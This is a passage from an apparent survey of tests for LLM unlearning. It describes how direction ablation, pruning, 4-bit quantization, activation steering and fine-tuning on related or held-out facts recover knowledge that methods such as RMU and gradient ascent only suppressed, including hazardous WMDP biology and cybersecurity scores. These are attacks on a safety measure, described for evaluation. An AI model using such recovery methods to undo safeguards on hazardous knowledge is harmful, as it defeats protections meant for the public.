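$$h' = h - (h \cdot d)\,d.$$

The dot product $h \cdot d$ measures how far $h$ extends along $d$. The subtraction removes that component and leaves the other 4,095 dimensions of a Zephyr hidden state unchanged. The test score is the model's accuracy, measured from its output in the usual way.

RMU is an obvious candidate for this test because it pushes all hidden states on hazardous text toward the same long random vector. Suppose a hidden state has only three entries and is $(3, 4, 0)$ in the original model and $(3, 4, 100)$ after RMU. Each layer of a model like Zephyr rescales its input before using it. Scaled to length 1, the original state becomes $(0.6, 0.8, 0)$ but the RMU state becomes roughly $(0.03, 0.04, 1)$, so the later layers receive very little of the useful signal. Ablating the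 third direction restores $(3, 4, 0)$. If RMU had fully reached its training goal, the hidden state would equal the random vector, and ablation would leave only zeros. Ablation therefore works only to the extent that the original signal is still present in the hidden state after RMU.

Deleting a random direction also does very little damage to the model. *Beyond Forgetting* (Dang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) proves that a random direction in a high-dimensional space is almost certain to be nearly perpendicular to any given concept's direction. In 4,096 dimensions, the paper's formula gives a chance of less than one in 300 million that the overlap exceeds 0.1, on a scale where 1 means identical. The proof assumes that all directions are equally likely. This is not quite true of RMU, because its random vectors have only positive entries.

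In the summer of 2024, two researchers spent a few days trying direction ablation on the RMU version of Zephyr. On hazardous prompts, the model's hidden states became much longer and began to differ sharply from the original model's at the input to layer 8, where RMU's forget loss applies. Its replies were mostly blank lines, repetitions of "The" and broken phrases. After ablation, the hidden states were much closer to the original ones and the model wrote fluent text again, but it didn't always recover the original model's knowledge. To one biology question that the original model answers with a specific example, the ablated model replied in good English that no example was known.

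On the WMDP questions, ablation recovered about 71% of the lost score in biology and 45% in cybersecurity. The two researchers concluded that RMU has a shallow part, the random vector that overwhelms the hidden states, and a deep part that remains after ablation. To explain the deep part, they suggested that RMU changes what certain neurons write into the hidden state but not what activates them. Neurons that used to contribute facts on hazardous topics may now write the random vector instead, so deleting that vector doesn't restore the facts. Their preliminary experiments on this idea were inconclusive.

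The shallow part is well supported, because a single direction applied identically to every question cannot encode which of four letters is right for more than a thousand questions. A few points of the recovery may come from shortcuts in the options that only a coherent model can exploit. The evidence for the deep part is much weaker, because that part is whatever one edit failed to recover, and a better estimate of the direction might have recovered more.

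A later test recovered more. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (Dang, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) applied both ablation and pruning, which deletes selected weights, to an RMU model. The table gives the paper's scores in percent, with the recovered shares calculated from them in brackets.

| Subject | Original | After RMU | After ablation | After pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
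| Biology | 64.5 | 28.0 | 61.2 (91%) | 53.9 (71%) |
| Cybersecurity | 44.3 | 28.6 | 39.8 (71%) | 40.6 (76%) |

On these figures, the deep part could account for at most 9% of the lost biology score and 29% of the lost cybersecurity score. Łucki and colleagues, who ablated a separate direction at each layer, also recovered a large part of the lost scores. Dang, Nguyen and colleagues built newer variants of RMU that replace its random vector with a meaningful one, such as a direction associated with truthful answers. This lowered Zephyr's WMDP score from 54.4% to 28.2% and made its answers on other topics more truthful, but the variants were not robust to ablation and pruning either.

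One of RMU's developers replied to the 2024 experiment that the method was meant for closed services, whose customers don't have the weights and so can't ablate anything. The developer also wondered whether RMU should count as unlearning or as a robust form of refusal. The reply is a fair defence of RMU's practical use, but it isn't evidence that RMU removes knowledge from the model.

### A mixed test

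Direction ablation is hard to classify as either an internal or a behavioural test because the experimenter changes hidden states but judges the result by the model's answers. How it is classified can reverse a ranking of internal tests against behavioural ones. On RMU models, Li and colleagues' linear probe found almost nothing, while ablation recovered most of the lost biology score. Internal tests therefore detected the suppressed knowledge if ablation counts as internal, but missed it if only tests that read hidden states do.

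The two results are compatible. Without ablation, the swamped layers never compute the answer, so a probe can't find it there. Ablation gives these layers a usable input, which lets them compute the answer with weights that RMU never changed.

### Pruning

Pruning sets some of a model's weights to zero. To use it as a recovery test, the experimenter estimates how much each neuron matters for text on the forgotten subject and for ordinary text, then deletes the neurons that matter only for the forgotten subject. Pruning can't add a fact, but the choice of neurons should not depend on the questions used for scoring.

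*Erase or Hide* (September 2025) offers an explanation for why deleting neurons active on a subject can bring back knowledge of it. Unlearning can create what the paper calls spurious unlearning neurons, which suppress the target knowledge while leaving it in place. If the suppression depends on a fairly small number of these neurons, deleting them lifts it. But deleting a neuron can't restore any part of a fact that it carried before unlearning overwrote it. This could be why pruning recovered less of the biology score than ablation did. In cybersecurity, the difference of 0.8 points is small enough to be chance.

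Engineers also prune models to make them smaller, without targeting any subject. *Composable Interventions for Language Models* (2024) combined this kind of pruning with unlearning on WMDP and found that pruning a model before applying RMU could make the unlearning much less effective, especially if many weights were removed. For gradient difference, pruning after unlearning worked best. Ordinary pruning therefore can't replace targeted pruning as a recovery test.

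### Lower numerical precision

Quantization stores each weight with fewer digits to save memory. With $N$ bits per weight, the simplest scheme rounds a weight $w$ to the nearest multiple of a step $\Delta$:

$$Q(w) = \Delta \cdot \mathrm{Round}\left(\frac{w}{\Delta}\right), \qquad \Delta = \frac{\max |w|}{2^{N-1}}.$$

If the largest weight in a group is 200, the rounding step is 25 at 4 bits and about 1.6 at 8 bits. Suppose unlearning has moved a weight from 30 to 33. At 4 bits both values round to 25, so the change disappears. At 8 bits they round to about 29.7 and 32.8, so most of the change survives. Rounding uses no data on the forgotten subject, so it is one of the edits least likely to teach the model the answers being tested.

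*Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect on MUSE, a benchmark that includes a retrained model as a baseline. Models unlearned with methods that also protect the retain set kept on average 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to lose. Rounding the weights to 4 bits raised this to 83%, while rounding to 8 bits changed little.

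The table shows how closely the models reproduced the wording of the Harry Potter books, on a 100-point overlap scale. Two of the methods add the ordinary retain loss, and the other two penalize drift from the original model's predictions on the retain set. The last column rescales the 4-bit scores so that the rounded retrained model is at 0% and the rounded original is at 100%.

| Model | Full precision | 4-bit | Share above baseline at 4-bit |
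|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 85.3 | 100% |
| Retrained without the books | 14.3 | 13.6 | 0% |
| Gradient ascent + retain loss | 0.0 | 17.9 | 6% |
| Gradient ascent + drift penalty | 13.0 | 75.6 | 86% |
| NPO + retain loss | 0.4 | 66.0 | 73% |
| NPO + drift penalty | 12.4 | 70.9 | 80% |

This is strong evidence of suppression in the last three models, because rounding cannot add the text of a novel to a model and the retrained model did not improve. The model trained by gradient ascent with the retain loss seems to have lost the wording, but rounding raised its score on questions about the books from 2.9 to 33.7, compared with rounded scores of 36.8 for the original model and 24.1 for the retrained one. An RMU model was practically broken at full precision, scoring zero on the retained material, but rounding raised its score on the wording of the books from 14.2 to 50.5.

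Zhang and colleagues attribute the recovery to how little the weights change. Unlearning methods use low learning rates and protect the retain set, so the unlearned weights stay close to the original ones and mostly round to the same values. *QUAIL* (January 2026), which found the same recovery in most of its baseline methods, reports that more than 99.9% of the weights fall in the same rounding interval before and after unlearning. Scores on retained material are also consistent with this explanation. For the four models in the table, they ranged from 34 to 59 at full precision but from 50 to 53 after rounding, close to the rounded original model's 50.5.

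The learning rate can't fully explain this, though. The fine-tuning that taught the original model the books used the same learning rate as the unlearning, and most of what it taught survived 4-bit rounding. For some reason, rounding removes the effects of unlearning more easily than the effects of that fine-tuning.

Zhang and colleagues also tested knowledge from pretraining, using questions about famous people. The original model scored 76.4. Gradient ascent lowered the score to 27.6, and rounding raised it to 49.3, recovering 44% of the loss. Training the model to reply that it does not know the answer lowered the score to 25.7, and rounding raised it to 47.3, recovering 43%. By this test, gradient ascent hid the facts about as shallowly as refusal training did, while rounding recovered only 16% of the loss after NPO.

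Results from 2026 are mixed. *DurableUn* (Khan and Sohel, May 2026) unlearned TOFU authors by training an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a frozen model. Simulated 4-bit rounding of the adapter raised accuracy on the forget set from 0.028 to 0.262 for gradient ascent and from 0.008 to 0.151 for gradient difference, and barely changed accuracy on the retained authors. This recovery did not appear when the adapter was merged into the model before 4-bit rounding.

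Khan and Sohel's simulated 8-bit models were probably broken. They also conclude that 8-bit rounding is harmless, because every method scored exactly zero on the forget set at 8 bits. But their NPO and RMU models had hardly forgotten anything, scoring about 0.6 at both full precision and 4 bits, and harmless rounding would have left those scores near 0.6 at 8 bits.

Several newer methods hold up better when the weights are rounded. On WMDP, the scores of *KUDA* (February 2026) and *RA$^2$* (October 2026) stayed close to their full-precision values at both 8 and 4 bits. The method in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (June 2026) had mixed results on MUSE at 4 bits, where its score rose by 9.4 points to 28.8 on questions about the forgotten news but fell by 5.4 points to 25.5 on questions about the forgotten books. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget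 Loss Landscapes Interaction* (September 2026) still treated recovery at 4 bits as an open problem, and reduced this recovery by making the forget loss less sensitive to small changes in the weights.

A method can pass the rounding test without removing the knowledge. Rounding mainly undoes small weight changes, so larger changes that suppress the knowledge just as superficially can survive it. Zhang and colleagues' own remedy is partly to raise the learning rate, which makes the changes larger. Rounding can also move scores on any material, so a rise on forgotten material needs a control. *OPEN-MMUNLEARNING* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026), a test suite for models that handle both images and text, therefore counts such a rise only in comparison with a matched control set.

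### Steering with a rewritten question

Activation steering adds a vector to the hidden states instead of deleting one. Seyitoğlu, Kuvshinov and colleagues (2024), in *Extracting Unlearned Information from LLMs with Activation Steering*, compute a different vector for each question and need only the unlearned model. They write several versions of the question $Q$ with the telling names replaced. For "Who is Harry Potter's best male friend?", a version might ask about somebody called David Smith. With $A_\ell$ for the hidden state at layer $\ell$ and $Q^*_1, \dots, Q^*_N$ for the rewritten questions, the steering vector is

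$$S_\ell(Q) = A_\ell(Q) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} A_\ell(Q^*_n).$$

The subtraction cancels most of what the questions have in common, such as grammar and the idea of a best friend, and leaves whatever the model still associates with Harry Potter. Seyitoğlu and colleagues add a multiple of this vector while the model produces the first token of its answer. The vector comes from questions alone, so it can't supply the answer.

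They tested the method on WHP with 62 questions and sampled 2,000 answers to each. Their score measures how well a word's frequency among the samples separates right answers from wrong ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The original Llama-2 scored 0.98, WHP 0.75, and WHP with steering 0.92. Steering therefore recovered 74% of the lost score, although the share of questions answered correctly could have changed by a different amount. The right answer became more frequent for many questions and slightly less frequent for a few.

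On 40 TOFU questions about two invented authors, correct answers were as rare after steering as before, or rarer. In a model where ROME, a method for editing single facts, had replaced true facts with false ones, steering weakened the false answers but did not bring back the true ones. Seyitoğlu and colleagues suggest that a subject as broad as Harry Potter has many connections to its facts, so strengthening the general association is enough to recover some of them, whereas a model may have learned an invented author's birthplace from a single sentence. This is plausible, but the three experiments also used different models and unlearning methods, and the TOFU facts may have been erased from the model.

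*The Geometry of Ignorance* (Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues, November 2026) separated some of these factors. It applied five unlearning methods to three models and three well-known subjects, Harry Potter, Star Wars and Shakespeare, and then tried steering. Only gradient ascent consistently brought the steering score close to chance. Gradient ascent may have removed more knowledge, but it is also the method most likely to damage a model overall. Only 26 or 27 of roughly 45 unlearned models met the paper's standards for both forgetting the subject and keeping other knowledge. On Llama-3-8B, gradient ascent reduced the overlap with the right answers to zero but hardly changed the hidden-state geometry that Peleg and colleagues associate with knowing a subject. A failure of steering is therefore not a sign that the knowledge is gone.

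### When an edit recovers nothing

Each edit depends on finding the right thing to change. Direction ablation normally finds its direction by comparing the unlearned model with the original. A company checking its own unlearning has both models, but an outsider may have only the unlearned one. The outsider can instead compare how the unlearned model processes prompts on the forgotten subject and prompts on other subjects. The resulting direction mixes the suppression with the subject itself, so deleting it may remove something the model needs to answer.

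Even with a good contrast, one direction may not be enough. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) examines the reverse use of ablation, in which researchers delete the direction a probe has found and treat a fall in accuracy as proof that the model needed the information. Suppose a model stores a value $y$ twice, as $(y, y)$, and the probe reads the first entry. Ablation gives $(0, y)$. The old probe fails, but a new one can read $y$ from the second entry. The model's accuracy collapses if it uses the first entry and stays the same if it uses the second, but the information is still there in both cases.

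Jiang found both patterns in small models trained on tasks such as tracking how deeply brackets are nested. In one model, ablation removed nearly a third of the task accuracy, yet a newly trained probe still read the nesting depth perfectly. On two other tasks, deleting one direction lowered accuracy by at most 4.9%. Jiang then deleted directions one by one until no linear probe could read the answer or 100 directions were gone. This removed 78% to 98% of the accuracy above chance in nine of ten cases, while deleting the same number of random directions removed at most 3.9%.

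None of these models had undergone unlearning, but the same problem arises when a researcher ablates a direction to lift suppression. If unlearning has added interference along two directions and the researcher removes only one, the other may still mask the signal and keep the score at chance. Jiang's check also applies here. After an ablation that recovers nothing, the researcher can train a new probe to distinguish the edited hidden states from the original model's on the same prompts. If the probe succeeds, some of what unlearning changed is still in place, and the failed ablation provides little evidence about whether the knowledge is gone. Even if the probe fails, there may be remaining differences that no linear probe can detect.

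## Fine-tuning tests and the problem of reteaching

Unlike direct editing, fine-tuning doesn't require the experimenter to know what to change in an unlearned model, because training adjusts whichever weights make the new text more probable. If those adjustments also undo whatever keeps the unlearned facts out of the output, the model outputs them again.

The main objection to these tests is that fine-tuning may reteach the model the facts, in which case a model that had never learned them would do just as well. Some early tests are open to this objection. *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (Hu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) points out that one earlier experiment trained the Harry Potter model on the first three novels, which directly answer some of the questions used for scoring.

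Other experimenters count the training steps a model needs before it answers correctly again, assuming that recovering a suppressed fact is quicker than learning a new one. Deeb and Roger object that the count has no baseline. If the answers return after 50 steps, that is little evidence that the facts were only suppressed unless we know how many steps a model that never learned them would need.

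Experimenters have four ways to keep the answers out of the training. They can train on very few examples from the forget set, on text unrelated to the forgotten subject, or on related text that leaves out the answers. They can also train on some of the forgotten facts and score the model only on others that are independent of them.

### Few examples and unrelated text

A handful of examples can't contain the answers to a thousand quiz questions. Łucki and colleagues needed only ten examples, all unrelated to the hazardous subjects, to recover most of what RMU had suppressed. But when fine-tuning on so few examples recovers nothing, there may have been too few to undo the suppression. Adding examples from the forget set makes the test stronger but also makes it more likely that some of them give away answers.

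Fine-tuning on unrelated text avoids that trade-off. The cleanest demonstration again comes from images. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) made image classifiers unlearn particular training pictures, after which the classifiers got around 50% of those pictures right. After further training on the retained pictures alone, accuracy on the forgotten pictures rose to nearly 100% for a wide variety of unlearning methods. A network retrained from scratch without the forgotten pictures stayed at 50%. Nearly all of the rise must therefore come from information that the unlearned networks still had, rather than from hints in the retained pictures.

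Fine-tuning on unrelated text has been less reliable with language models. Hu and colleagues used gradient ascent to lower a model's multiple-choice score on WMDP to 24.67%. Training it on gibberish raised the score only to 25.05%, while training on general text about the subject raised it to 47.79%. Someone who had tested only with gibberish would have wrongly concluded that the knowledge was gone.

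### Related text without the answers

Hu and colleagues focused on related text in a study first released in June 2024 and published in 2025. They distinguish "relearning", in which training brings back knowledge the model still has, from "learning", in which the training text supplies that knowledge.

In one experiment, Phi-1.5, a small Microsoft model, learned TOFU's profiles of invented authors and then unlearned ten of them by gradient ascent. Hu and colleagues trained it again on question-answer pairs that mentioned only one book by each author, then asked for the other titles. For Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, the training text mentioned *Promise by the Seine*. Before this training, the unlearned model had invented a book called *Tensor Law*, but afterward it correctly named *Le Petit Sultan*. As a control, they gave the same training to a copy of Phi-1.5 that had never seen the profiles.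 It produced none of the missing titles, while the unlearned model produced 20% to 40% of them, depending on how long the training lasted.

In another experiment, they trained Llama-2-7B on Harry Potter material, applied Eldan and Russinovich's unlearning method, and then trained it on excerpts from which they had removed every sentence containing "Hermione" or "Granger". Asked who campaigns for the rights of house-elves, the unlearned model had answered "Emily". After training on the excerpts, it answered "Hermione Granger", a name that did not appear in them. In both experiments, the missing words returned in more than 70% of cases after brief unlearning, and less often after longer unlearning. Longer retraining did not always help, and on TOFU the success rate eventually fell. Testing only at the end of retraining can therefore miss a recovery that was visible earlier.

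To explain these results, Hu and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on lists of English first names in which the pair "Anthony Mark" appeared several times. They unlearned the lists until the model never produced the pair, then retrained it on the same lists cut off at "Anthony". The model again wrote "Mark" after "Anthony", although no retraining text contained "Mark" in that position. When the pair had appeared seven times in the original lists, it returned in 100% of the tests after the longest retraining. With three appearances it returned in 23%, and with one it never did. They argue that unlearning lowers the probability of each word without breaking the associations between words, so restoring one word brings back the next, and that strong associations survive unlearning better than weak ones.

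The results on hazardous knowledge are less secure. Hu and colleagues had GPT-4 grade written answers to 70 WMDP questions from 1 to 10. The original Zephyr scored 5.92. After unlearning by gradient ascent it scored 1.27, and after further training on general public information it scored 6.2. It would be odd for a model to regain more knowledge than unlearning had suppressed, so GPT-4 may have given higher scores to answers that were fluent and on topic. Training on related text could produce such answers without recovering any particular fact. The controls with never-trained models cover the TOFU titles, the name lists and the wording of a Harry Potter novel, but not WMDP. The multiple-choice scores are firmer evidence, because Hu and colleagues checked that the related text contained no answers to the questions.

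For RMU, the result depended almost entirely on the kind of question. Training on related text raised the multiple-choice score from 30.9% to 48.1%. The original model had scored 51.8%, so the recovered share was 83%. The grade for written answers rose only from 1.89 to 2.24, a recovered share of 9%, and most of the replies still repeated a single token. The multiple-choice result shows that much of the knowledge was still in the weights, which a test based only on written answers would have missed.

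### Subject or sentence form

It is still unclear why some texts restore unlearned facts better than others. Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark called BLUR that includes training texts at three levels of relatedness to the unlearned material. For Harry Potter, the closely related text describes Harry, the loosely related text is about wizards and magic, and the unrelated text is Lorem Ipsum, a mock Latin filler. The table shows how much each model's answers overlap in wording with the original model's answers, on a 100-point scale.

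| Forgotten subject | Unlearning method | Before training | Closely related text | Loosely related text | Lorem Ipsum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter | Gradient ascent | 29.1 | 49.1 | 34.8 | 29.2 |
| Harry Potter | NPO | 28.0 | 49.2 | 33.4 | 28.6 |
| WMDP | Gradient ascent | 12.2 | 31.0 | 16.7 | 15.5 |
| WMDP | NPO | 8.0 | 26.1 | 16.9 | 14.6 |
| 200 famous people | Gradient ascent | 18.3 | 28.6 | 27.5 | 15.8 |
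| 200 famous people | NPO | 10.9 | 24.7 | 25.9 | 9.6 |

Hu, Kale and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning on text closer to the unlearned material generally recovers more of it. They also write that every kind of text improved the scores, but scores on the famous people fell after training on Lorem Ipsum. The small gains from Lorem Ipsum on WMDP may not be recovered knowledge. Unlearning had left those models writing text that was very improbable under the original model, so almost any training might make their sentences more normal and increase the overlap.

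Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) dispute the ranking in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*. BLUR trains once through each text, so models trained on longer texts get more training steps. Yoon and colleagues gave every text the same number of steps and took the best score reached during training. Most of the advantage of closely related text disappeared, and for Harry Potter even Lorem Ipsum did about as well as the other two texts. Taking the best score is reasonable when scores fluctuate, but it doesn't distinguish recovered facts from recovered fluency.

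Yoon and colleagues propose that the form of the sentences matters more than the subject. They tested this on TOFU by asking unlearned models for the full names of forgotten authors, given a birthplace and a date of birth. One training set contained other questions about the same authors. The other contained questions in the same form ("What is the full name of the author born in ...") about different authors that the models were supposed to remember. To measure how alike two sentences $s_1$ and $s_2$ are, they used

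$$\mathrm{Sim}(s_1, s_2) = 1 - \frac{d(s_1, s_2)}{\max(|s_1|, |s_2|)},$$

where $d$ is the smallest number of single-character changes that turns one sentence into the other and $|s|$ is a sentence's length. The average similarity to the test questions was 0.45 for the questions in the same form and 0.23 for the questions about the same authors.

Training on questions in the same form consistently recovered more than training on questions about the same authors. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, the same-form questions brought the names back quickly, while the same-author questions brought back none. This is striking because the same-author questions contain the names, so training on them is closer to reteaching. The same-form questions can't have taught the names, since they are about different people.

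The proposed explanation is that unlearning mostly suppresses stock phrases. TOFU's answers repeat formulas such as "The full name of the author is", and Yoon and colleagues found that unlearning made these formulas improbable faster than the names that follow them. Training on other authors restores the formula, and the model then produces the name. This resembles the case of "Anthony" and "Mark", with a whole phrase in place of the first name.

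To test the idea, Yoon and colleagues had GPT-4o reword the questions to be forgotten in many ways before unlearning. Models that unlearned the reworded set for 50 steps no longer recovered any names and kept more of their other knowledge. But the retraining questions kept their original wording, so their similarity to the forget set fell from 0.45 to 0.22. Part of the improvement may therefore be due to a weaker test.

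Form is unlikely to be the whole explanation. In Hu and colleagues' multiple-choice experiment on WMDP, a German version of the related text raised the score to 43.8%, close to the 47.8% with the English version, although the two share little wording. TOFU is also unusually repetitive. An experimenter who doesn't know which kind of similarity matters can choose training facts that match the test questions in both subject and form, as Deeb and Roger did.

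### Removal as zero information

Deeb and Roger formally define their strict standard for removal. If the World Health Organization had been founded in 1949 instead of 1948 and the training data had said so, unlearning that removed the founding year should still produce the same final weights, apart from random variation between training runs.

Let $Y$ be the true answer, treated as a random quantity, $\theta$ the weights after the original training, and $U$ the unlearning method. The fact is removed if and only if

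$$I(U(\theta); Y) = 0.$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another:

$$I(X; Y) = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y) \log_2 \frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}.$$

The result is measured in bits, so if 1948 and 1949 are equally likely, learning the right year provides one bit. Mutual information is zero only when the two quantities are independent, so under this definition even someone with unlimited skill and computing power could do no better than guess.

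The definition applies only to facts that are practically impossible to guess. Anyone who knows what the World Health Organization is can rule out a founding date in the Middle Ages, and unlearning the exact year doesn't require a model to lose that ability.

Nobody can calculate this quantity for a real model, because there is only one history and so only one value of $Y$ to train on. Accuracy over many facts gives a lower limit, though. If a quiz has four equally likely options and someone can use the weights to get a share $a$ of the answers right, a standard result called Fano's inequality implies that the weights hold on average at least

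$$2 - H(a) - (1-a)\log_2 3 \quad \text{bits per fact},$$

where $H(a) = -a\log_2 a - (1-a)\log_2(1-a)$. At 25% accuracy this is zero, and at 83% it is about 1.07 of the two bits needed to pick one of four options. At 0% accuracy it is 0.42 bits, since reliably wrong answers are informative too. The inequality gives only a minimum.

### The held-out test

The held-out fine-tuning test applies this idea. Deeb and Roger's easiest example uses invented birthdays, such as "Aidan Li was born in 1965" and "Alla Nelles was born in 1936". The experimenter first fine-tunes the model on several hundred of them, then divides them at random into five equal parts and makes the model unlearn all five. The experimenter then trains the unlearned model on four parts ($T$) and scores it on the fifth ($V$).

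Knowing Aidan Li's year of birth does not help a model guess Alla Nelles's. If a model fine-tuned on Li's year then gets Nelles's right, it can't have learned hers from that training. But the unlearning treated both facts in the same way, so training that lifts the suppression from one may also lift it from the other. Because the facts in $T$ give no information about those in $V$, the experimenter can train on hundreds of facts without reteaching the ones being tested.

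Deeb and Roger present this as a contest between a developer, who chooses the unlearning method $U$, and an attacker, who knows $T$ and tries to recover $V$:

$$\min_U \max_{\text{Attack}} \; \mathbb{E}_{(T,V)}\Big[\mathrm{Accuracy}_V\big(\mathrm{Attack}_T(U_{T \cup V}(\theta))\big)\Big].$$

The developer wants accuracy on $V$ to stay as low as possible under the best possible attack. Fine-tuning on $T$ is only one attack, so low accuracy after it does not show that accuracy would stay low under the best one.

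Their main experiments used Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, and four datasets, each with 628 facts for training and 157 for scoring.

- Years asks when events of the 20th century happened, for example the release of the arcade game Pac-Man in 1980.
- The MMLU dataset groups exam subjects into ten broad categories, with four for training, one for scoring and five to retain.
- WMDP-Deduped keeps only 785 of the 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions. Deeb and Roger dropped questions that test skills and aggressively filtered out similar ones, because two questions about the same fact would bring back the reteaching objection.
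- Random Birthdays contains the invented names and years. It is the only one of the four that the model had to learn by fine-tuning.

They tested gradient difference, RMU and a third method that trains the model on every wrong option as if it were true. They applied all three to plain sentences but retrained and scored the models on multiple-choice questions, so a model could not pass merely by failing at one format. For the main comparison, they chose the strength of unlearning so that accuracy on retained material fell by no more than 5%.

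On the three datasets from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every method. This rate is the unlearned model's accuracy after retraining divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining, not the share of the lost score that was recovered. If the original model scores 80% both before and after retraining, and unlearning lowers the score to 30%, a recovery rate of 88% means that retraining raises the score to about 70% and recovers about 81% of the loss. The figures still leave little doubt that most of the knowledge was suppressed.

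The need to preserve other abilities doesn't explain the failure. When Deeb and Roger made RMU so strong on Years that accuracy on the retained material fell to 25%, retraining still recovered the forgotten years. It often recovered them when unlearning used no retain loss, too. Retraining also restored most of the accuracy on WMDP-Deduped that the RMU version of Zephyr released by Li and colleagues had lost.

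One weakness of the datasets from pretraining is that the facts in $V$ have to be independent of both $T$ and everything else the model retains. For example, one question in Years is when Juan Carlos I became King of Spain, with the options 1971, 1973, 1975 and 1978. Anyone who knows that Franco died in November 1975 can work out the answer. A retrained model would therefore get some of these questions right by inference, and a never-trained baseline for Years might be well above 25%. Still, such clues seem very unlikely to account for nearly all of the recovery on three different datasets.

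### Controls and an exception

A never-trained baseline is easy to make for the birthdays. Deeb and Roger gave the same retraining to a model that had never learned them, and its best accuracy was 31.2%. Guessing on 157 questions would average 25%, with a standard error of about 3.5 points, and the best of many runs should be somewhat above 25%. The training facts therefore contain almost no information about the test facts.

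The exception also came from the birthdays, where the recovery rate was less than 35% after gradient difference or training on wrong answers, but still high after RMU. If the original model scored about 98% on the birthdays, as it did in a related experiment, a recovery rate of 35% corresponds to an accuracy of 34%. The model never trained on the birthdays scored 31.2%, which would count as a recovery rate of 32%. This test therefore does not distinguish models unlearned with either of the first two methods from a model that never knew the facts.

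Deeb and Roger got this result only after correcting a mistake. In the first version of the dataset, some names appeared twice with different birthdays, and retraining did recover the unlearned years. After a reviewer asked about duplicates, Deeb and Roger replaced them, and most of the recovery disappeared for these two methods. The results for the other three datasets did not change. The correction shows how sensitive the test is to whether the facts are independent.

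A negative result like this could also mean that the test can't detect suppressed birthdays. To check, Deeb and Roger built a model that was certain to contain the birthdays. They froze the upper half of its layers and trained the lower half until the model got 98% of the birthdays right. Then they froze the lower half and applied gradient difference to the upper half, so the weights that stored the facts could not change. They used other random birthdays as the retain set, so the upper half had to suppress some people's birthdays and not others', rather than block all answers about birthdays.

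Accuracy on the forgotten birthdays fell from 98% to 35%, while accuracy on the retained ones was 82%. After the held-out retraining, accuracy on the forgotten birthdays rose to 83%, which recovered 76% of the loss and was about the same as the score on the retained ones. The test can therefore detect suppressed birthdays, at least when the suppression is confined to the upper layers. Deeb and Roger say it is unclear how well this carries over to models that hide knowledge in a less artificial way.

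They tentatively explain the exception by suggesting that fine-tuning makes superficial changes, which further training can easily reverse. The randomness of the facts might also matter, since each name is unconnected to anything else in the model. But the exact year of an event is also a fairly isolated fact, and the years from pretraining came back. One dataset isn't enough to settle the question. Hu and colleagues also recovered some fine-tuned facts, book titles from TOFU, after a fairly short unlearning. Still, an unlearning method tested only on recently fine-tuned facts may look more thorough than it is.

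Deeb and Roger acknowledge several limits of the test. The experimenter has to try many training settings before trusting a low score, particularly with methods built to resist fine-tuning. Sets of independent facts are difficult to build. The test doesn't cover skills such as programming, since practice on some programming problems helps with others. It may also fail if each fact is hidden separately in the model, for example in different layers, because training on one fact then wouldn't help recover another.

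### One suppressor or several

Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning*, based an unlearning method on this last limit. They suggest that ordinary unlearning creates a single mechanism, an "inhibitor", that suppresses the whole forget set. Training on any part of the set would disable the inhibitor and restore all the facts. If so, using separate inhibitors for different groups of facts should make recovery harder.

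Their method divides the forget set into groups, say A, B and C. At the first stage, the model unlearns A while training keeps B and C intact. At the second, it unlearns A and B while keeping C. At the last, it unlearns all three. This is meant to create one inhibitor for A alone, one for A and B, and one for the whole set. Retraining the model on C should then disable only the last inhibitor, leaving A and B suppressed. Retraining on A, which all three inhibitors cover, should disable them all and bring back B and C as well.

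Qian and colleagues first tried two groups, A and B, in a toy classifier that had to recognise clusters of points on a plane. After ordinary unlearning, retraining on B raised accuracy on A to 93%. After layered unlearning, accuracy on A reached only 30% with the same retraining, but retraining on A still raised accuracy on B to 96%. They then applied the method to Zephyr with three groups of WMDP questions. The table shows accuracy on a group left out of the retraining, which used either multiple-choice questions or plain text.

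| Trained on | Scored on | Unlearning | After multiple-choice training | After plain-text training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | A | RMU | 43% | 50% |
| C | A | Layered RMU | 26% | 36% |
| B | A | RMU | 41% | 48% |
| B | A | Layered RMU | 31% | 44% |
| A | C | RMU | 45% | 49% |
| A | C | Layered RMU | 50% | 54% |

The barrier appears where the theory predicts. Training on C with multiple-choice questions left the layered model's accuracy on A at 26%, practically chance, while training on A raised its accuracy on C to 50%. When SimNPO replaced RMU, layering also reduced recovery, but by about the same amount in both directions.

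The 26% score after multiple-choice training does not establish that knowledge of A was removed. Plain-text training on C raised the same score to 36%, which suggests that the model still had some knowledge of A that the multiple-choice training did not recover. But the plain texts could also have taught the model something about A, because documents on related subjects are more likely to overlap than quiz questions are. Nobody can separate the two explanations without a never-trained baseline.

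The effect of layering on Deeb and Roger's test depends on how the experimenter chooses the training facts. They split theirs at random, so a training set of four fifths of the facts would almost certainly include many from group A, and training on those should disable the inhibitors that cover the rest of A. An outsider who had facts only from group C would do much worse. Random selection therefore helps the test work when the facts are hidden in a few large groups, but not when a method hides every fact separately. Qian and colleagues doubt that their own method could hide every fact separately. Each stage needs careful tuning, and the model has to distinguish the groups in every pair, the number of which grows roughly with the square of the number of groups.

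## The Harry Potter model under eight tests

*Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, by Lynch, Guo and colleagues, applied eight tests to one model, whereas most of the studies described so far applied one kind of test to many. The model was WHP, which Eldan and Russinovich had made from the chat version of Llama-2-7B. The paper came out in February 2024, four months after WHP, and was the first broad comparison of its kind. Of the 17 earlier papers it surveyed, one had used a fine-tuning test, two had looked for knowledge inside the model, and none had done both.

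### The Familiarity score

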